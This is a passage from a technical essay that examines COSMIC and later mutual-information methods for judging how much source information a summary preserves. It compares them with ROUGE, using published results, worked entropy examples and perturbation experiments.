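In *COSMIC*, Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) tried to measure directly how much of a source's information its summary preserves. They estimated the mutual information between sources and summaries for a range of summarisers and compared the results with ROUGE and other metrics on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Multi-News.

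They start with the example of a political adviser who writes a briefing for a politician. The briefing succeeds if the politician makes the same decisions after reading it as they would after reading the original documents. On this view, an adviser who doesn't know which decisions will come up should preserve as much information as possible.

In their main comparison, Darrin and colleagues computed ROUGE-L against the source. Only their test on *SummEval* covers the standard use of ROUGE.

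### From texts to nats

Nobody can list the probability of every possible news article, so COSMIC works with embeddings. For each summariser it takes four steps:

1. A language model called AnglE turns every source and every summary into an embedding.
2. An estimator called KNIFE learns how the source embeddings are distributed, which gives an estimate of the entropy H(T).
3. KNIFE learns to predict a source's embedding from its summary's embedding, which gives the conditional entropy H(T|S).
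4. The mutual information is the difference, I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S), in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Pichler, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks*, designed KNIFE for quantities that vary continuously, as the numbers in an embedding do. For these, the sum in Shannon's formula becomes an integral, h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, known as differential entropy. KNIFE approximates the unknown density p with a weighted sum of Gaussian bell curves:

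p̂(x) = Σ u_m · N(x; b_m, A_m).

Here u_m is the weight of the m-th curve, b_m is its centre, and A_m determines its spread and shape. Training adjusts all three to make the observed embeddings as probable as possible, and the entropy estimate is the average of −log p̂(x). For the conditional entropy, a neural network takes the summary's embedding as input and outputs the weights, centres and shapes. A summary is informative if the network can use it to narrow down the source's embedding to a small region.

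Suppose an embedding were a single number, normally distributed across all articles with a standard deviation of 1. Its differential entropy would be ½ ln(2πe), or 1.42 nats. If knowing the summary reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, the remaining entropy would be −0.88 nats. Differential entropy can be negative, unlike the entropy of a coin toss or a race. The mutual information would be 1.42 − (−0.88) = 2.30 nats, which equals ln 10 because the standard deviation fell to a tenth of its original value.

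COSMIC models the embeddings with four bell curves. Darrin and colleagues considered using only one, but plots of the embeddings showed several clusters. The number of curves made little difference to the results.

COSMIC measures the information that a particular predictor can extract from a particular embedding, which is narrower than Shannon's mutual information. Many summarisers always write the same summary for the same article, and for these Shannon's measure equals H(S), the entropy of the summaries. A summariser that output only a different serial number for each article would get the highest possible value. It wouldn't score well on COSMIC, because KNIFE probably couldn't predict an article's content from the embedding of its serial number.

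Shannon's mutual information is the same in both directions, but the information that a limited predictor can extract depends on the direction. Darrin and colleagues report that predicting summaries from sources "did not yield consistent outcomes", so they predict sources from summaries. They also found no interesting correlations between the scores of individual summaries and performance on later tasks. We can therefore use COSMIC to rank summarisers, but not to determine which of two summaries of an article kept more information.

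### How accurate are the estimates?

KNIFE's estimates get less accurate as embeddings get longer. Pichler and colleagues tested it on data from a single normal distribution, where the right answer is known. The average error was 0.05 nats for lists of 10 numbers and 2.8 nats for lists of 64, and sentence embeddings typically contain hundreds. On CNN/DailyMail, the top four summarisers in COSMIC are within 0.33 nats of one another. The test error varied little from run to run, so some of it may cancel out when summarisers are compared on the same articles. Even so, such small gaps are not good evidence that one summariser preserved more information than another.

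The error can also go in either direction. An imperfect density estimate makes the data look less predictable than they are, so both entropy estimates tend to be too high. Their difference can be too high or too low, depending on which entropy estimate has the larger error.

More data wouldn't necessarily fix this. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit on methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound must hold with 99% probability for any distribution, and N is at least 50, it will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats.

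The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. If we draw N articles and they are all different, the collection might be unlimited, or it might contain only a few times N² articles, because N draws from a collection of that size seldom include a repeat. The entropy of the smaller collection is only a little more than 2 ln N, so we can't use the sample to guarantee an entropy much higher than that.

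With all 312,000 articles in CNN/DailyMail, the limit is about 30 nats. COSMIC's estimates for that dataset range from 44 to 56. They may still be useful. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information as a difference of two entropies, though they note that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. But COSMIC's estimates depend on the embedding and on the assumption that four bell curves describe it well. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) works with the words themselves and reports 361 and 603 nats for BART's summaries in *SummEval*, using two versions of one method. COSMIC's estimate for a large version of BART is 55.5 nats on CNN/DailyMail, the source of *SummEval*'s articles.

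### Thirteen summarisers on three datasets

The appendix to COSMIC lists ROUGE-L against the source and estimated mutual information for 13 summarisers on each dataset. Most are versions of BART or PEGASUS, two language models that developers often train further on a particular collection of summaries. The table shows five of the 13. PEGASUS-arXiv was trained further on scientific papers, and PEGASUS-large had only general training. DistilBART-XSum-12-1 is a compressed version of BART trained on XSum.

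| Summariser | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, nats | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, nats | Multi-News, ROUGE-L | Multi-News, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS-arXiv | 0.10 | 44.37 | 0.14 | 43.38 | 0.05 | 39.87 |
| DistilBART-XSum-12-1 | 0.04 | 49.70 | 0.08 | 46.52 | 0.03 | 44.13 |
| PEGASUS-Multi-News | 0.16 | 53.89 | 0.27 | 49.01 | 0.06 | 46.71 |
| PEGASUS-large | 0.20 | 53.73 | 0.27 | 47.92 | 0.07 | 47.86 |
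| BART-large-CNN | 0.18 | 55.54 | 0.32 | 52.36 | 0.10 | 48.71 |

ROUGE-L and mutual information rank the first two summarisers in opposite orders on all three datasets. The same is true of PEGASUS-arXiv and each of the other two summarisers trained on XSum.

Length explains the difference in ROUGE, because summarisers trained on XSum learn to write one sentence. XSum references average 23 words, and a summary of that length can't have an F1 above 0.06 against a 780-word article. PEGASUS-arXiv scored 0.10, which requires at least 41 words. DistilBART-XSum-12-1 therefore could not match that score on an article of average length.

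Mutual information looks more sensible than ROUGE here. Darrin and colleagues also scored the summaries with the SEAHORSE metrics, which are models trained on human ratings to estimate how likely a person is to answer yes to questions about a summary. On CNN/DailyMail, summaries from DistilBART-XSum-12-1 had an average probability of 0.21 of containing the main ideas and 0.83 of being comprehensible, compared with 0.08 and 0.45 for PEGASUS-arXiv.

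Despite these reversals, the two measures usually agree. Over the 13 summarisers, their rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is about 0.68 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.88 on XSum and 0.81 on Multi-News. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L and mutual information put 54 of the 78 pairs of summarisers in the same order and 17 in opposite orders. The other seven pairs tie on ROUGE-L. Of the 17 reversals, 11 involve PEGASUS-arXiv or PEGASUS-large.

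Much of the agreement comes from the difference between summarisers that copy several sentences and those that write one reworded sentence. On CNN/DailyMail, the five summarisers trained on that dataset have ROUGE-L scores of 0.13 to 0.18 and mutual information of 54.7 to 55.5 nats. The three trained on XSum all have a ROUGE-L of 0.04 and mutual information of 46.4 to 49.7 nats. Longer summaries can hold more content and have more words to match, so almost any sensible measure of retained information would rank these two groups in the same order as source ROUGE.

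Without the XSum group and PEGASUS-arXiv, the correlation among the remaining nine summarisers falls to about 0.13. Also excluding PEGASUS-large raises it to 0.63. Nine summarisers are too few to determine how well source ROUGE tracks mutual information when the summaries are similar in length.

PEGASUS-large seems to copy accurately but choose the wrong sentences. It has the highest ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail but only the ninth-highest mutual information. By the SEAHORSE metrics, it is also the most faithful of the 13 summarisers, with an average probability of 0.87 that the source supports the summary. Yet the probability that its summaries contain the main ideas is only 0.26, compared with 0.49 for BART-large-CNN.

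On CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS-Multi-News and PEGASUS-large have nearly the same mutual information, at 53.9 and 53.7 nats. But PEGASUS-Multi-News's summaries are more likely to contain the main ideas (0.47) and less likely to be supported by the source (0.63). Summarisers with similar mutual information can therefore differ widely in salience and faithfulness.

The XSum results suggest that mutual information would disagree more with ROUGE when ROUGE is computed against the reference. On XSum articles, summarisers trained on XSum retain 46.5 to 47.1 nats, while those trained on CNN/DailyMail retain 51.3 to 52.8. Yet training on a dataset usually raises ROUGE scores against its references, as in BRIO's large lead over GPT-3 on XSum. A user who wants a one-sentence summary might well prefer the summariser that preserves less, but COSMIC has no length penalty, so its scores don't reflect that preference.

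### Do classifiers reach the same conclusions?

When ROUGE and mutual information disagree, we need another test to decide which is right. Ideally, people would use the summaries for real tasks, but Darrin and colleagues considered this impractical on a large scale. Instead, they used four automatic classifiers, which labelled a text's sentiment, emotion, policy area and whether ChatGPT had written it. They ran each classifier on the sources and the summaries, counted how often the labels differed, and correlated each metric with how well the summaries preserved the labels.

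A fifth test compared each summary's embedding with its source's, using a different language model from the one in COSMIC.

| Metric | Sentiment | ChatGPT detector | Policy | Emotion | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| ROUGE-L against the source | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

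Mutual information beats ROUGE-L on all four classifiers, but only by 0.04 to 0.09, and BERTScore beats both. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to know whether such small gaps would persist with other summarisers.

The largest gap, 0.81 to 0.29, is in embedding similarity. COSMIC's estimate measures how well one embedding predicts another, which gives it an advantage in a test that compares embeddings. Using two different language models reduces this circularity, but both models probably learned to represent similarity between texts in much the same way.

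The ChatGPT detector is an odd test of retained content. If a journalist wrote the article and a computer wrote the summary, a perfect detector should give them different labels. Matching labels are more likely to reflect similar style, which is easy to achieve by copying. Sentiment and emotion labels also depend partly on tone. The policy classifier comes closest of the four to testing whether a summary preserves what the article is about. However, a summary could name the right policy area and still misreport the decision.

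The appendix makes the comparison less certain because it has two tables of correlations with the same caption but different numbers. In one, mutual information beats ROUGE-L on all four classifiers, as in the main results, for example by 0.65 to 0.54 on sentiment and 0.83 to 0.71 on policy. In the other, ROUGE-L does better on emotion (0.37 to 0.10), the ChatGPT detector (0.72 to 0.51) and a topic classifier (0.65 to 0.33), mutual information does better on policy (0.69 to 0.57), and neither correlates with sentiment. The choice of summarisers and settings evidently matters at least as much as the choice between the two metrics.

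The two tables do agree that the correlation between ROUGE-L and mutual information is about 0.55. This is lower than the rank correlations for the 13 summarisers, and the two measures can often disagree at that level.

Length may account for some of these results too. Darrin and colleagues found that classifiers were generally more likely to give longer summaries the same labels as their sources. Source ROUGE also tends to rise with length, so part of its success in predicting the labels could come from length. They argue that mutual information doesn't merely measure length, because PEGASUS-arXiv remained uninformative on CNN/DailyMail even when it wrote longer summaries.

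### Human ratings and imitations of them

The *SummEval* comparison uses ordinary ROUGE, scored against references. The table below gives COSMIC's reported system-level correlations (Kendall's τ) with the human ratings.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE-1 against references | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
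| ROUGE-L against references | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

ROUGE-1 is slightly ahead of mutual information on relevance and on the other three qualities. But with 16 systems, a difference of 0.04 means that only about two pairs of systems are ranked in a different order. ROUGE-L is well behind, so the comparison depends on which version of ROUGE we pick. The correlations of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L with relevance are also higher here than the 0.41 and 0.24 that *SummEval* reported, so the set-up must have differed.

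The metrics in the table didn't use the same data, either. *SummEval* has human ratings for only about 1,700 summaries, too few to train KNIFE, so Darrin and colleagues estimated mutual information from the systems' unrated summaries. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. The extra data gives mutual information a steadier average for each system. Still, it nearly tied with ROUGE-1 without needing any human-written summaries, which is a respectable result. But the table provides no evidence that mutual information matches human ratings better than ROUGE-1 does.

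The SEAHORSE metrics allow a larger comparison, although they are models' estimates of how people would rate the summaries. In one of the two appendix tables, mutual information has a correlation of 0.77 with the presence of the main ideas and 0.56 with support from the source, compared with 0.28 and 0.42 for ROUGE-L. In the other table, the correlations are almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.39 for mutual information and 0.50 and 0.38 for ROUGE-L. The main text is also inconsistent. Darrin and colleagues first report that mutual information correlates well with support from the source, and later that the two are uncorrelated and could therefore complement each other.

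Mutual information also had a correlation of 0.80 with conciseness in the first table, which surprised the researchers. Longer summaries usually retain more information, so a measure of retained information should not favour concise ones. They suggest that strong language models write summaries that are both concise and informative, or that the conciseness metric is flawed.

### Can mutual information guarantee a low error rate?

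Darrin and colleagues also argue for mutual information on theoretical grounds. Let C be the answer to some question about the source, such as its policy area, and let P_e be the error rate of the best possible guess at C from the summary. They prove two bounds:

- P_e ≤ 1 − κ·exp(I(T;S)), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the summariser.
- P_e ≥ R⁻¹(I(T;S)), where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the rate-distortion function for C. It gives the lowest error rate possible with a given amount of information.

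As mutual information rises, the upper bound falls and the lower bound falls or stays the same. They conclude that more mutual information means better performance on any task, even one nobody has thought of yet.

For the upper bound, suppose we guess each answer with the probability it has given the summary. The proof shows that we will be right at least exp(−H(C|S)) of the time, and the best possible guesser will do no worse. The answer is a function of the source, so given the summary, we can't be more uncertain about the answer than about the source, and H(C|S) ≤ H(T|S). The best guesser's error rate is therefore at most 1 − exp(−H(T|S)). Since H(T|S) = H(T) − I(T;S), this is the bound above with κ = exp(−H(T)).

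For the lower bound, suppose C has m equally likely answers. Then

I(T;S) ≥ ln m − H_b(P_e) − P_e·ln(m − 1),

where H_b(P_e) is the entropy, in nats, of an event with probability P_e. This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For a yes-or-no question, an error rate of 10% requires at least 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, the same figure as for the bridge summariser that gets one verdict in ten wrong.

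Both bounds are correct, but they don't imply that more information means fewer errors. In the earlier example, an article gives the council's verdict and which of eight councillors spoke first, with all 16 combinations equally likely. One summariser gives only the speaker's name, and another only the verdict.

| Summary gives | Mutual information | Upper bound on verdict errors | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
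|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | 3 bits | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| The verdict | 1 bit | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

The first summariser conveys three times as much information and has the better upper bound, but readers who want to know the verdict can only guess it. The bounds allow a wide range of error rates, and more information about the source doesn't necessarily lower the error rate on a given question.

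With real articles, the range covers nearly every possible value. The lower bound is zero whenever the mutual information is at least as large as the uncertainty about the answer. A question with ten equally likely answers has an entropy of 2.3 nats, while COSMIC's lowest mutual information estimate for any summariser is 39.9 nats. At that value, a question would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ equally likely answers for the lower bound to rise above zero. The lower bound therefore doesn't distinguish between the summarisers on any classifier in the study.

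The upper bound on the error rate has the opposite problem, because it is practically 100%. A typical CNN/DailyMail article holds about 5,850 bits more than its summary can, so at least that much uncertainty about the article remains after we read the summary. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1 − 2⁻⁵⁸⁵⁰.

COSMIC's own estimates can't be used in the formula, because the proof requires ordinary entropy and KNIFE estimates differential entropy. For BART-large-CNN on CNN/DailyMail, the estimated H(T|S) is −16.05 nats, which would give an error rate of at most 1 − exp(16.05), or about minus nine million. The step from H(C|S) to H(T|S) fails here because differential entropy can be negative, while uncertainty about a label can't.

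The case for COSMIC therefore depends on the measured correlations. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "potentially loose" but cite the classifier results as evidence that the relationship holds in practice.

### Why the values can't be compared across datasets

BART-large-CNN has an estimated mutual information of 55.5 nats on CNN/DailyMail, 52.4 on XSum and 48.7 on Multi-News. Mutual information depends partly on how varied the sources are, so the highest figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model preserves most on CNN/DailyMail. In the council example, an accurate summariser conveys 1 bit if every article is about the bridge but 2 bits if half of them are about a school, although it does equally well in both collections.

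Within one dataset, this isn't a problem. For all 13 summarisers on CNN/DailyMail, the mutual information and the remaining entropy, H(T|S), add up to an H(T) between 39.48 and 39.52 nats. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on H(T|S), or how precisely the summaries predict the source embeddings. On XSum and Multi-News, H(T) is about 34.0 nats.

Dividing by H(T) might seem to correct for the difference. Darrin and colleagues define normalised mutual information as

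I(T;S) / H(T) = 1 − H(T|S) / H(T).

With ordinary entropy, this would be the share of the uncertainty that the summary removes, from 0 to 1. The estimates for BART-large-CNN follow.

| Dataset | H(T) | H(T\|S) | I(T;S) | I(T;S) / H(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 39.49 | −16.05 | 55.54 | 1.41 |
| XSum | 34.03 | −18.33 | 52.36 | 1.54 |
| Multi-News | 34.02 | −14.69 | 48.71 | 1.43 |

A summary can't preserve 141% of an article. The ratio exceeds 1 because H(T|S) is negative. It also has no fixed meaning, because differential entropy depends on the units of measurement. In the example of an embedding with a single number, the ratio was 2.30/1.42, or 1.62. Multiplying every embedding by ten leaves the texts and the mutual information unchanged but raises both entropies by 2.30 nats, so the ratio drops to 2.30/3.72, or 0.62.

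The datasets also rank differently under each of the three measures. By mutual information, BART-large-CNN does best on CNN/DailyMail, followed by XSum and Multi-News. By remaining entropy, the order from best to worst is XSum, CNN/DailyMail and Multi-News. By the normalised measure, it is XSum, Multi-News and CNN/DailyMail.

Darrin and colleagues proposed the normalised version because different models had summarised different articles in the SEAHORSE collection of summaries. Only 91 of the 10,000 English items were common to all the models, and the smaller models happened to get more varied articles, which inflated their mutual information. Normalised scores correlated only weakly with the collection's human judgements, and Darrin and colleagues advise against comparing models across datasets for now. Their tests in French, German and Spanish gave mixed results, which they blame on poor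 multilingual embeddings.

### Estimating information without embeddings

Researchers have since looked for estimates that don't depend on an embedding. Foresti and colleagues object that turning words into continuous numbers may lose some of the words' structure and requires a suitable embedding for each application.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, the study of one language model that compresses a text for another, uses the probabilities that language models assign to words. For each summary z of a document x, it compares the probability of writing z after reading x with the average probability of writing z over all N documents in the collection:

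log p(z|x) − log( (1/N) Σ p(z|x_l) ).

The estimate is the average over all summaries. It can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of documents, which is about 3 nats for 20 documents and 6.9 for 1,000. A summary gets the maximum if it is far more probable given its own document than given any other, and one unusual name could be enough to make it so. Once every summary is easy to match to its document, including more of the document's content can't raise the estimate. On a set of synthetic medical records, the estimates for the largest models from two of the three families tested reached this limit.

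Below the limit, the estimate seems to track something useful. On a collection of web pages, it had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. On the medical records, larger compressors from the same family usually produced summaries with more mutual information, and a second model answered more questions correctly from them. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen-2.5 conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter version, in summaries less than a quarter as long.

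The same study prompted compressors to write summaries of three, six or nine sentences. For Qwen-2.5 on the medical records, neither the estimated information nor the accuracy of the second model's answers changed much with length. The ceiling on the estimate might explain why the estimate changed little, but not why accuracy did. These summaries were written to help answer a specific question, and the extra sentences evidently added little that the second model needed. ROUGE recall against the source, by contrast, could be up to three times as high for nine sentences as for three, if the sentences were equally long.

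## What happens when summaries are altered or trained to score well

Summarisers differ in length, copying, accuracy and choice of facts all at once, so a correlation can't show which of these ROUGE responds to. If we instead alter one thing in a summary, such as the verdict, and score it again, any change in the score must come from that alteration. Because we made the alteration ourselves, we also know what happened to the information and don't need people to rate the result.

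### What the formula predicts

We can work out many of the results for ROUGE by hand. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so "Monday the approved bridge council on the" gets a perfect score against "The council approved the bridge on Monday". Suppose we start with an exact copy of a 56-word reference, the average length for CNN/DailyMail, and damage it in one way at a time. The F1 scores are as follows.

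| Change to the copy | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 1.00 | Near 0 |
| Insert "not" before a verb | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Replace "approved" with "rejected" | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Add a 14-word sentence about something else | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Delete the last 14 words | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Replace 14 scattered words with synonyms | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Deleting a quarter of a summary's text lowers its ROUGE score, as it should if ROUGE measures preserved information. But substituting harmless synonyms lowers the score far more, and reversing the main fact barely lowers it. Inserting "not" doesn't change ROUGE-1 recall at all, because every word of the reference still has its match. Adding an irrelevant sentence removes no information, yet it lowers the score several times as much as reversing the main fact.

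Real summaries match only part of the reference, and deleting text from them can even raise the score. If we remove k words that supplied m of the matches, F1 rises whenever

m / k < F1 / 2.

Cutting a sentence from a summary with a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 0.40 raises the score when fewer than a fifth of the sentence's words count as matches with the reference, even if the sentence reports a central fact that the reference omits.

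### Damaged words and sentences

Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, damaged computer-written summaries of British annual reports. They dropped words, swapped neighbouring words, or had a language model replace words, making roughly one change per ten words. The table gives the percentage of summaries for which each metric scored the intact version strictly higher than the damaged one.

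| Metric | Words dropped | Neighbours swapped | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 83 | 0 | 98 |
| ROUGE-2 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| ROUGE-L | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| BERTScore | 61 | 63 | 67 |
| BARTScore | 64 | 60 | 66 |

BARTScore uses the probabilities that the language model BART assigns to a text. BARTScore and BERTScore gave the intact summary the higher score only slightly more than half the time. The zero for ROUGE-1 follows from its formula, which gives both versions exactly the same score.

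ROUGE-2's apparent advantage over ROUGE-1 depends on what we want to measure. A reader can still understand nearly everything in a report when an occasional pair of words is swapped. As a measure of preserved information, then, ROUGE-1 correctly stays the same, while ROUGE-2 falls too much. Dropping words is a better test because some of them carry facts, but even there the percentages record only whether the score fell, not whether it fell by a sensible amount.

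Cachola and colleagues made larger changes to reference summaries from four collections of scientific papers, using 50 documents from each. When they added up to five sentences from unrelated documents, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell with each added sentence. But the informativeness scores given by two language models tended to rise with the number of irrelevant sentences, with rank correlations of 0.85 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.75 for Prometheus-7B.

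That counts in ROUGE's favour if we want summaries to stay on topic, but it isn't evidence that ROUGE measures how much source information a summary preserves, because all the original sentences were still there.

Cachola and colleagues also had Llama lengthen and shorten each summary while keeping its content. ROUGE and BERTScore changed by more than 5% in both cases, while the question-based SummaQA stayed within 5%. We would expect this if ROUGE responds to wording and length. But a model that shortens a summary may well drop some of its content, in which case some fall in the score would be correct.

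They rebuilt each summary one sentence at a time and report that ROUGE tended to fall as the summary became more complete, which is hard to believe. This can't happen if the complete summary was the reference, because the first k words of an n-word reference have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 2k/(k + n), which rises steadily to 1 as k approaches n. The paper doesn't make clear which text they scored against, so this result can't count as evidence against ROUGE.

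### Changed facts

*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to introduce a factual error into every sentence of a set of reference summaries by replacing a few words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell, whereas the paper's own fact-checking score dropped significantly. The researchers kept the edits small because they thought that writing new sentences would penalise ROUGE and BERTScore unfairly, so the small fall in ROUGE is partly a result of the design. The edits are still a legitimate test of faithfulness, because a single wrong word can make a summary false.

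*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) covers six Indian languages. The researchers changed names and numbers, negated verbs, deleted sentences and added off-topic ones. ROUGE was more sensitive to these changes overall than BERTScore or COMET, a metric trained to predict human ratings of translations. Negation affected ROUGE markedly in Tamil and Telugu but had little effect in the other four languages.

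Adding an off-topic sentence lowered ROUGE the most. The researchers presumably made their changes to the references and scored unaltered machine summaries against them. They describe the changes as noise in the "reference outputs", and they had chosen ROUGE-2 recall, which can fall when words are added to the reference but not when they are added to the summary being scored. If they did alter the references, the experiment shows how much bad references distort scores, but it doesn't directly test whether ROUGE detects damage to a summary.

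*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that even metrics designed to check facts gave different scores after controlled edits that preserved a summary's meaning.

These experiments prove that ROUGE can miss a reversed verdict, but not how often real summarisers reverse verdicts. The experimenter decides how many words to change, and that choice largely determines how much the ROUGE score changes. Summarisers that make real errors also differ in other ways. One that invents facts may imitate the style of the references better than its rivals, as on XSum, or it may be worse at everything, in which case ROUGE would give it a low score for other reasons. *Revisiting Metric Reliability* accepts that controlled changes can't "fully capture the complexity of real-world textual noise".

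### Accurate, distorted and lazy summaries

A compromise is to have a model write whole summaries badly on purpose. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, summarise each text under 29 instructions. Four called for accuracy, ten for a style such as poetry or technical jargon, ten for distortions such as changed facts or selective omissions, and five for minimal effort. Robertson and Koyejo treated the accurate and stylised summaries as preserving information and the rest as degrading it.

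They scored the summaries in four main ways:

- ROUGE-1 F1 against the human reference.
- Mutual information between pairs of summaries, estimated from the probabilities that Llama-3.3-70B assigns to their words.
- TVD-MI, which comes from asking GPT-4o-mini whether two summaries seem to have the same source.
- A model judge, in which GPT-4o-mini picks the better of two summaries, either with or without seeing the source.

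To calculate TVD-MI, we need some pairs of summaries that share a source and some that don't. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of same-source pairs that the model identifies correctly, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of different-source pairs that it identifies correctly. Then

TVD-MI = TPR + TNR − 1.

If the model correctly classifies 90% of the same-source pairs and 80% of the others, the score is 0.7. A model that labels every pair "same source" has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A model that labels pairs at random also scores 0.

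TVD-MI takes its name from total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the two distributions are of same-source pairs and randomly matched pairs. No test for telling them apart can score higher than this distance, so TVD-MI is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error.

The test doesn't use the source. But if two summarisers summarise the same article independently, the data-processing inequality implies that one summary can't share more information with the other than with the article. A high score therefore implies that each summary retains something from the article.

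Total variation distance is also easier to certify than Shannon's mutual information. Robertson and Koyejo extend the limit that McAllester and Stratos proved. With N samples, no general method can reliably guarantee more than ln M nats of mutual information, or a total variation distance above 1 − 1/M, where M = 2kN² and k sets how rarely the limit may fail. For 200 samples and k = 100, the limits are about 16 nats and almost exactly 1.

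The drawback is that 1 is also the maximum score. Once summaries are easy to match, adding more of the article's content can't raise TVD-MI. The capped estimate in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* has the same problem.

The next table shows how well each method separated the two groups of summaries on the three news datasets. The figures are Cohen's d, the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of that gap across articles. Robertson and Koyejo set 0.5 as the threshold for success before running the study.

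| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Multi-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Log-probability mutual information | 2.06 | 1.89 | 1.53 |
| TVD-MI | 5.87 | 6.69 | 6.55 |
| Judge with source | 3.55 | 3.39 | 4.06 |
| Judge without source | 0.72 | −0.28 | 0.54 |

ROUGE-1 passed the threshold on four of the seven summarisation datasets, including CNN/DailyMail and Multi-News but not XSum. When the judge was not given the source, it rated the degraded XSum summaries higher on average than the others. TVD-MI did best on all three news datasets, but the judge with the source did better than TVD-MI on medical papers (8.14 to 6.53).

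Style probably explains much of ROUGE's poor performance. Ten of the 14 instructions in the information-preserving group asked for unusual wording, and a poem that keeps every fact will share few words with a news summary. This sensitivity to wording is a fair criticism of ROUGE as a measure of information, but it doesn't mean that ROUGE would do as badly with summaries in ordinary prose.

The Cohen's d values for TVD-MI also make it look more decisive than it is, because they compare averages over many summaries of each article. Robertson and Koyejo also tested whether a pair of accurate summaries scored higher than a pair with one accurate and one degraded summary. On CNN/DailyMail, TVD-MI scored the accurate pair higher 76% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 71% for log-probability mutual information and 69% for the judge with the source. Guessing would get 50%. Robertson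 and Koyejo don't report this figure for ROUGE.

The paper breaks down the CNN/DailyMail scores by instruction. In this breakdown, TVD-MI is an average over comparisons with the other summaries, and the judge's score is the share of comparisons won.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accurate | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
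| Changed facts | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Hints of a conspiracy | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Low effort | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

ROUGE-1 sensibly ranks the accurate summaries highest among the model-written ones and the lazy ones lowest. The reference's score of 1 is uninformative because it is compared with itself. Changing facts lowered ROUGE-1 by a quarter, much more than a one-word edit would, because the model wrote a new summary for each instruction, changing the wording and length as well as the facts.

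TVD-MI fell by nearly half when the facts changed, but by only about a tenth when the model added hints of a conspiracy. The summaries with those hints still contained plenty of detail from the article, and a test for shared information isn't designed to find insinuations that the article didn't support. Robertson and Koyejo say that their method measures information shared with other summaries, not correctness.

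The judge's low scores for the human references are harder to justify, since it rated the conspiratorial summaries above them even when given the source. Length may partly explain this. The references averaged 43 words and the accurate computer-written summaries 106, so the judge may have favored detail. This difference in length also limits ROUGE-1 F1 to about 0.58 for a 106-word summary scored against a 43-word reference, however good the summary is.

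Robertson and Koyejo also tested attempts to manipulate the scores, and TVD-MI still distinguished accurate summaries from degraded ones better than the other methods did.

### Mismatched summaries

Foresti and colleagues paired each of BART's unaltered summaries from *SummEval* with its own article with probability ρ, or with a random article otherwise. The summaries contain no information about their paired articles at ρ = 0, and all the information that BART preserved at ρ = 1.

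If the true mutual information for correctly matched pairs is I, the value at intermediate ρ must lie between ρI − ln 2 and ρI. Someone who knew which pairs were genuine would have exactly ρI on average, and not knowing lowers this by at most the entropy of a fair coin toss, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats. When I is large, the mutual information therefore rises from zero almost linearly with ρ.

Their estimator, INFO-SEDD, hides words at random and trains a model to judge which words could fill the gaps. The more the article helps the model do this, the higher the mutual information. One version, INFO-SEDD-C, compares the distribution of summaries given their articles with the distribution of summaries in general. Another, INFO-SEDD-J, models articles and summaries jointly. Foresti and colleagues compared both versions with estimators that first turn words into continuous numbers, but not with the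 one used in *COSMIC*. Three of those other estimators appear below, with all values in nats.

| Estimator | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFO-SEDD-C | 7.5 | 170.0 | 602.8 |
| INFO-SEDD-J | 106.7 | 255.4 | 361.2 |
| HD-DIME | 0.0 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
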